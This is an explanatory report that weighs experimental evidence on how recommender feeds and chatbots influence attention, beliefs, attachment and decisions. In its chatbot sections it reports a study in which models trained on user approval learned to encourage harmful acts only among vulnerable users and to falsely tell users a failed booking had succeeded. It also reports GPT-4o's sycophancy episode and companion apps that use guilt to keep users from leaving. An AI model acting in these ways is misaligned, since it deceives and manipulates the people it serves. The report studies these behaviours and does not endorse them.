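A social media company's users come to it, whereas fraudsters and campaigns have to get a stranger to reply. The company's feed is also closer than any other widely used system to the loop that Chollet described. Feeds are good at holding attention, and some experiments show that they also shift opinions slightly, but there is little evidence that they can make people do particular things outside the app.

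### How a feed chooses posts

When someone opens the app, the recommender system first gathers candidates. It may pick about 1,500 posts out of hundreds of millions, some from accounts the person follows and some from accounts popular with similar people. A neural network then predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

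score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. The system records what the person does with them, and the company uses these records to retrain the network.

Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. In this example, the probabilities are invented and the like weight is 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with a reply weight of 2 | Score with a reply weight of 10 |
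|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| An angry complaint about a tax | 6% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Raising the weight given to replies puts the complaint first instead of the photograph, even though the posts and the user haven't changed.

Feeds can give some kinds of engagement far more weight than others. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Facebook used to count an angry-face reaction five times as much as a like. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that when Facebook cut the weight of that reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

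Companies choose weights partly by testing different versions on random groups of users and keeping the one that does best on measures such as daily visits. This is called engagement optimisation. The formula does not include what users believe afterwards or what they do elsewhere, so a feed's effects on time spent, on beliefs and feelings, and on actions outside the app each need separate evidence.

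### Time and habit

The strongest evidence is about how much time users spend on feeds. In 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, who spent about two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over 20 days, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks and 12 minutes a day lower for the next three. This suggests that part of people's use is habit.

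Some participants also got an app that let them set themselves daily limits. Access to the app cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, which suggests that some of them had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these services.

That figure covers everything that draws people to their phones, including messages from friends, so it doesn't measure the effect of ranking. An experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues during the 2020 American election isolates ranking better. For three months, they replaced the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Time on Facebook fell by about a fifth. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues moved some X users from a chronological feed to the company's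 algorithm. Those users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to reduce their use of X than users who stayed on the chronological feed.

People may also stay on an app because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students kept using it. But the students would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to stop. Much of what kept them on the app was fear of being left out, which a company can exploit without a clever algorithm.

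### Addictive design in the courts

In the United States, the main legal question in 2026 was whether companies are responsible for features that keep young people scrolling. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

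In August, an appeals court allowed more than 3,000 similar lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat to go ahead. It rejected the companies' defence under Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post (Mion, 2026, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*). Two weeks later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, put a hard cap on children's daily use and stop sending them notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement ended a federal trial in its second week, so the jury never decided whether Meta had deliberately designed its products to addict children. Jury selection for a further trial, against Meta and Snap, began in the autumn (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

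These cases are weak evidence about how much the features affect an ordinary user, because a verdict about one woman depends on her own history and a company may settle to avoid the risk of losing. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the scientific premise behind the verdicts. It also objects that the plaintiffs' lawyers avoided Section 230 by describing editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports a more limited claim than medical addiction, namely that many people use these apps more than they would like, partly out of habit.

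The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding under the Act that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission reached a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook, saying that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools and that Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) considers the legal basis of that finding contestable.

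In November the Commission accused TikTok of ranking videos in a way that draws users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want to see rather than signals such as how long they watch a video. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still challenge the evidence.

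TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, the company tested design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing the two groups could show how much repetition harms people on average, although one death cannot show what the changes would have done.

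### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments on feeds and political beliefs took place around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta worked with outside academics, who changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. The main political measure was polarisation, which includes how far apart people's opinions are and how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

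| Change | People | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected on polarisation or other political attitudes |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected on polarisation; less knowledge of the news |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected on eight measures of political attitudes |
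| Account switched off | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero on polarisation; mood better by 0.06 SD (Facebook) and 0.04 SD (Instagram) |

The changes to the feeds were substantial. People given the chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, yet their attitudes did not change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that the experiments on like-minded sources and reshared posts did not produce the fall in polarisation that many had predicted. With samples this large, the researchers would probably have noticed even a modest effect.

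Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that the period was unusual. Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of which changed its ranking algorithm, and the researchers estimated that the share of misinformation in people's feeds fell by about a quarter. The control group in the chronological experiment therefore used an algorithm that was temporarily showing less misinformation. Replacing it with a chronological feed made no detectable difference to attitudes, but Meta's usual algorithm might have had a larger effect.

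The experiments also changed only some individuals' feeds, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. If feeds change politics by rewarding politicians for angry posts, for example, everyone is affected, so comparing individual users cannot detect it. That would be an important effect on society, but an operator could not aim it at one person.

An earlier experiment did find political effects from leaving Facebook. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues paid about 1,700 Americans either to deactivate their accounts for four weeks or to carry on as usual. Deactivation reduced the polarisation of views on policy by 0.16 standard deviations and improved wellbeing by 0.09, but people also knew less about the news. Leaving a platform removes its posts, arguments and an hour a day of screen time, so this result is little evidence of what ranking does.

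### What the algorithm adds

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users rate posts selected by the platform's algorithm and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They did not prefer these posts to the ones in the chronological feed, so the algorithm was predicting what they would react to rather than what they wanted.

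The ratings measure people's immediate reactions to a few posts. To test effects over a longer period, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. About two-thirds of those who stayed on the chronological feed viewed him positively, so if the algorithm improved nobody's view of him, it changed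 the answer of about one in nine people who would otherwise have been positive. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. Among people who had already been using it, those who moved to the chronological feed ended up with almost the same opinions as those who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an opposite shift as large as the original one.

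Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to changes in whom people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. Some people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have kept appearing even in a chronological feed. This may also explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since they removed ranking after it had influenced whom people followed for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may also react to the algorithm differently from others. The two groups' age, education and other recorded characteristics did not account for the difference, though their personalities might.

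The experiment did not test whether X's owner, Elon Musk, intended to steer users towards his own views. Another study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The shift in views seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. An operator could more easily use such a feed to push sympathisers further in one direction than to convert opponents.

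### Changing the ranking on purpose

Researchers have also built rankings designed to change a particular attitude, which is closer to what a manipulative operator would do. During the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X and gave them a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer of the posts became about 2 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more became about 2.5 points colder.

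*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested whether such changes last and add up by comparing five alternative rankings with the ordinary feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit, among more than 9,000 people over six months. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation. On average, the alternatives reduced it by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is far too small to notice in any one person, even after six months of exposure. But the designers also tried to keep the feeds engaging, and the rankings did not learn which posts changed each user's attitudes.

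Researchers have found similar limits with video. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side of a political issue, such as gun control or the minimum wage. The slant affected which videos people chose but had no consistent effect on their policy opinions. The experiments tested only short-term exposure, and they could not rule out an influence that takes months or a strong effect on a few susceptible viewers.

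In a more artificial setting, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement made audiences more divided and led them to consume more extreme content. Liu's experiments show that people can consume such content without adopting its views.

Together, the experiments suggest that feeds have a small average effect on some opinions. People's views of current events seem easier to change than their party loyalties, and selecting for hostile posts has a larger short-term effect than changing the general mix of posts.

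### Facebook's tests on emotion and voting

Much of the fear that feeds can control people comes from two experiments that Facebook ran on its users. In January 2012, it hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 people for a week, without telling them. Adam Kramer and colleagues reported the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The secrecy caused an outcry, and the journal published a statement of concern about the lack of consent. The effect was tiny, and the study measured the words people wrote, which may not reflect their feelings.

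The other experiment measured an important action, voting. On the day of the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with a button to report having voted and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. One group of about 600,000 people saw the message without the friends, and another group of about the same size saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues then checked public voting records for a sample of users.

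The message with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, while the message without them had no detectable effect. If half of the control group voted, the message with pictures persuaded less than 1% of the people who would not otherwise have voted. Across 60 million people, that still produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes, and the researchers attributed another 280,000 to the effect on close friends of the people who saw the message.

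Facebook could therefore have helped a candidate in a very close election by showing the message only to likely supporters. It could not have relied on the message to get any particular person to vote, since for every extra voter it produced directly, more than 250 other people saw it and behaved as they would have anyway. The experiment tested only a single, openly displayed reminder at the top of the feed, and nobody has published a comparable test of whether changing the ranking of ordinary posts affects turnout.

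### Political and commercial advertising

Political ads appear in the same feeds, and their effects on votes have been just as hard to detect. In another of the 2020 experiments, which included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. That may be partly because campaigns aimed most of the ads at their own supporters, often to raise money.

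The campaign that showed people an average of 754 advertisements raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among those who already leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 points among those who already leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could easily be due to chance.

Commercial advertising can be more effective. Randall Lewis and David Reiley worked with Yahoo and a large American retailer on an experiment with 1.6 million customers. Online advertisements raised the customers' purchases by about 5%, enough to make the campaign profitable. About 93% of the increase came from sales in shops, and 78% came from people who never clicked on an advertisement.

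Clicks can also overstate an advertisement's influence, because they may come from people who would have visited the site anyway. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that when eBay stopped paying for search advertisements that appeared when people typed the company's name, almost everyone who would have clicked on one reached the site through an ordinary search result instead.

### Why attention is a poor guide to belief and action

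A feed can learn to hold someone's attention without learning how to change their beliefs, mainly because it is trained on reactions to posts and rarely gets data on what people think or do later. A reply to an angry complaint about tax might come from someone who agrees with it or someone who is furious at its author. If the company trains the system to get replies, both count as success and lead to more posts of the same kind.

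An operator that wants to influence users' beliefs also has to accept losing some of their attention. If it wants a user to support the tax, the best available post might be a dry official explanation with a score of 0.06. With a reply weight of 10, the complaint scores 0.46, so the operator has to add a bonus of more than 0.40 to put the explanation first. It would lose little attention by doing this once a day, but doing it all day would fill the feed with posts the user doesn't want to read, and the user can easily open a rival app. The operator could instead choose more entertaining posts that support the tax, if other users have written any.

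The operator could avoid the mismatch by training the system directly on the action it wants. Advertisers already do this with purchases. When someone buys a product on another website, the shop often reports the sale to Meta, whose system then looks for people likely to buy, not just click. In a study of many thousands of advertisers, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that losing this information would raise the typical cost of gaining an extra customer by roughly a third. Even with the information, each extra customer cost about $40, which implies that the advertisements did not cause most people who saw them to buy.

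Measuring the effect on actions is difficult even with huge samples. Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large advertising experiments that together cost $2.8 million. People's spending varies so much for other reasons that the typical estimate of an advertiser's return had a margin of error of more than 50 percentage points in each direction. If experiments of that size barely show whether a campaign paid for itself, data on one person's occasional purchases are unlikely to show which posts caused them. A system can pool data from similar people, but then it relies on averages again.

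## What happens when people rely on a chatbot for weeks or months

People who talk to a chatbot every day tell it what is worrying them and ask it what to do. Whoever controlled the chatbot might therefore have their trust, and would know more about them than the operator of a social media feed, who has to guess what users think from what they click.

Many young people already use AI like this. In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all the others used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a friend who could question what the AI told them.

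Using a chatbot for weeks or months might make people attached to it, dependent on it or obedient to it, and these are easy to confuse. Attached people feel close to the chatbot and miss it when it is gone. Dependent people find it hard to manage without it or to stop using it. Obedient people do what it suggests even when they would otherwise have refused. An operator who wants to steer someone needs obedience, but researchers have mostly measured attachment and dependence.

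### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether a chatbot's personality affects how attached people become to it (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They changed the personality with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, talk about its supposed feelings and show interest in the user's life, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They created five versions, from very cold to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half British politics.

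| Rating from 0 to 100 | Average lead of warm versions over cold ones (points) | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with warm ones |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier answers |

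Gausen summed up the result as decreased liking and increased wanting, though both changes were small. Over the month, participants' ratings of how engaging they found the chatbot fell by about 3 points for the warm versions and rose by slightly more for the cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

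The moderately warm version produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was about halfway in warmth between the trial's unmodified version and the moderately warm one, so an operator could get close to the maximum effect by making an ordinary chatbot a little friendlier.

People may say they are sad without feeling it strongly, so the researchers also tested what participants would do. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could then leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye, and about 44% said goodbye. In a separate group who had talked with the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Warm versions of the AI did not produce more goodbyes on average than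 cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose sadness at separation grew while their enjoyment fell, an early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. About one more person fitted it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional matters. But the researchers classified people only by whether each feeling trended up or down, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one, and the pattern falls well short of addiction.

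People's reliance on the chatbot depended more on what they talked about than on its personality. The reliance score was based on whether participants wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. Emotional conversations raised this score by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while a warmer chatbot personality raised it by 2.7. The gap between emotional and political conversations grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. An operator might therefore increase reliance more by getting people to discuss their personal problems with the chatbot than by giving it a warm personality.

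The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives after a month. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of ChatGPT in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject the user liked.

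People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the four-week trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for how participants had started. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more, so this result doesn't establish that the chatbot made people lonelier. Average loneliness fell very slightly during the trial, but without a group that had no chatbot, there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, was responsible.

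The randomised comparisons are better evidence, and their effects were small. In the American trial, people who had personal conversations scored 0.06 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than those who chose their own subjects. This seems to contradict the British trial, in which emotional conversations increased reliance. But the trials used different comparison groups and measured different kinds of reliance. The British trial measured wanting to discuss a problem with an AI, which is milder than feeling distressed without it, as measured in the American trial. Most people in the American trial used the chatbot little, averaging about five minutes a day, and only a few approached half an hour.

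Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had some people talk with the companion app Replika every day for three weeks while others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results for the trial's 183 participants, reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Part of what looks like dependence on a chatbot may therefore come from doing any activity every day.

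Participants in these trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to, whereas people who choose a companion may be lonelier or more interested in having one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and a survey cannot rule out that unhappiness led people to keep using the service. Of those who answered, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which shows that many users are able to stop.

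Users may also move easily from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. An operator could therefore build a relationship with a new user fairly quickly, and a rival could do the same with that operator's users.

Interviews and surveys show that dependence can be painful for some people. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Someone in that position lacks the protection that friends give most users of AI companions, because nobody else hears the AI's advice.

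### Why training on approval produces flattery

A company can make a chatbot flattering without meaning to. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful replies. If a reply counts as successful when the user clicks a thumbs-up button, the training favours whatever gets approval. That is usually a helpful answer, but it may also be praise, agreement or a comforting falsehood.

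The same process can teach a model to treat vulnerable people differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of users want encouragement to do something harmful. They approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%, respectively. A model that is honest with everyone gets 79.0% approval overall, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. A model that encourages only the vulnerable 2% gets 80.2%, so training for approval rewards identifying those users.

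In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, now long out of date, on the approval of simulated users played by another language model. In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

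In another setting, the booking system failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model lied less but became more likely to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the changes, particularly when the model misbehaved with only a few users.

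The experiment is good evidence of what training can do to a model, but almost no evidence of what such a model can do to people. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward harmful replies. In the therapy setting, these users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model did not have to change their minds. In another setting, the model did learn to push undecided simulated users towards harmful actions, but the researchers had arranged for those actions to turn out well in the short term.

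Five months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" as well as flattering people. It had earlier blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

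OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trial groups liked it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The British trial suggests that such tests will often mislead, since a warm chatbot's advantage was greatest on the first day. Making the model in that trial warmer also made it more likely to agree with users when it should not have.

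### How flattery affects decisions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people talk to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. The AI either flattered them or did not automatically take their side. On seven-point scales, those who talked with the flattering AI felt about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

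They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Despite the paper's title, this does not show dependence, because each person had only one conversation. The experiment also had no group that thought about the quarrel without AI, so some of the difference may have come from the other AI making people more self-critical.

The newest experiment on decisions did include such a group and got a more reassuring result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary AI, some discussed it with a more flattering version, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

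Conversations with the ordinary AI brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 SD, even though it gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of the 249 experts whom the researchers surveyed, 82% expected this kind of flattery to push people further apart. The extra flattery made choices converge less, but they were still no further apart than without AI.

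Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect flattery and discount it. If a friend praises every business plan you show her, you learn little from the praise, but you may still learn something when she questions the rent. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings. It also suggests that flattery would be dangerous when it is unexpected or stronger than the user is used to. People may find it harder to discount flattery about a quarrel with a sister than about a stock market forecast.

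*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated flattery, which neither of the previous experiments did. It studied 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI 12 times in three weeks. The researchers chose subjects on which encouragement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used a flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people who used a neutral AI. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one, at 5.51 points against 5.70, but spent just as much time with other people.

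The effect did not depend on how strong people's social ties were or how much they had trusted AI beforehand, so an operator could not have used either to pick out the users whom flattery would affect most. Participants who used the flattering AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, but of these reactions, only feeling understood grew over the three weeks.

### Guilt and curiosity at the end of a chat

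Some companion apps put pressure on users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In 37% of them, the app used a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing itself as physically holding them back. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that five of the six apps used such tactics. These replies are manipulation in the sense that doesn't require deception, because they exploit guilt and curiosity.

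The researchers then tested the tactics in chats with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. The starting point was close to zero, since most people stop typing once they have said goodbye. For example, a rise from one extra message for every ten people to 14 would be a fourteenfold increase but would still average fewer than two messages each.

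People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The experiment shows that a system can immediately influence a small action, though the operator may lose the user later. The participants came from the general public and had no long relationship with the chatbot, so the experiment does not show how the tactics affect someone who is already attached.

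### Lawsuits over self-harm

The most serious claims about long-term use are in lawsuits. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his suicide. In May 2025, a judge allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage, a court asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established what caused the boy's death.

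The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and given him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility. Chat records in cases like this are important evidence of what a model wrote and whether its safeguards worked, but they can't establish what the person would have done without the chatbot.

A handful of deaths also cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the estimate does not measure whether the chatbot made them better or worse. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots have eased suicidal thoughts in some users.

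Trials of ordinary adults cannot rule out rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would probably include no such case, but a service with 800 million users would have 80,000. Such harm would not give the operator control over users, because nobody would have chosen the victims or the outcome.

### Whether attached users do what the chatbot suggests

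In *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour*, Lachman (2026) imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her exhaustion, her divorce and her unpaid bills. When the hospital is short of staff, she asks the chatbot whether to accept extra shifts at a reduced rate. She trusts the chatbot, it has her history, and her employer wants her to say yes. To find out how much power the employer has, researchers would need to compare her with a similar nurse using the chatbot for the first time.

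The closest experiment on this is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked with an AI for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, some a version with a profile based on a long questionnaire, and some a version with neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI each day and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

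The researchers then tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. The AI proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose AI remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, though this could be due to chance. Everyone had already used an AI for five days, so the test could not show whether familiarity with it made people more gullible.

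Other evidence is mixed. In Gressel and colleagues' romance scam experiment, more people installed an app for an AI than for a human after a week of messages, but only 22 people took part. In Velez and colleagues' much larger political experiment, people had four weeks to get used to a chatbot before it began making hidden arguments, which had almost no effect. Friendliness alone does not seem to make a chatbot much more persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a warm manner nor replies adapted to the user's situation increased trust, and each on its own made the assistant less persuasive.

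Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could help show whether attachment increases an AI's influence over what people do. Every week, their participants discussed with the AI whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and the researchers plan to report the results separately. If people who talked to a warm chatbot gave more each week than people who talked to a cold one, that would be the first good evidence of such an effect. But giving away part of £5 is much easier than accepting badly paid shifts when exhausted.

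## Whether combined systems could steer a chosen person

An employer whose chatbot talks with an exhausted nurse every day could win her trust, record which suggestions she accepts, and adjust the next one accordingly. The last of the six premises is that feedback like this makes influence stronger over time, as Chollet's loop requires. In laboratory games, machines have used feedback to steer simple, repeated choices. In ordinary life, researchers have tested only parts of the loop. The loop is also much harder to run when a decision is rare and the person cares about it.

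### Training a machine to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built and tested a steering system in three stages. They first recorded people playing a simple game and trained a neural network to imitate them by predicting a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train the steering system against this imitation, rewarding it whenever the imitation did what they wanted. They used the imitation because training needed far more rounds than human volunteers could have played. Finally, they tried the steering system on new people.

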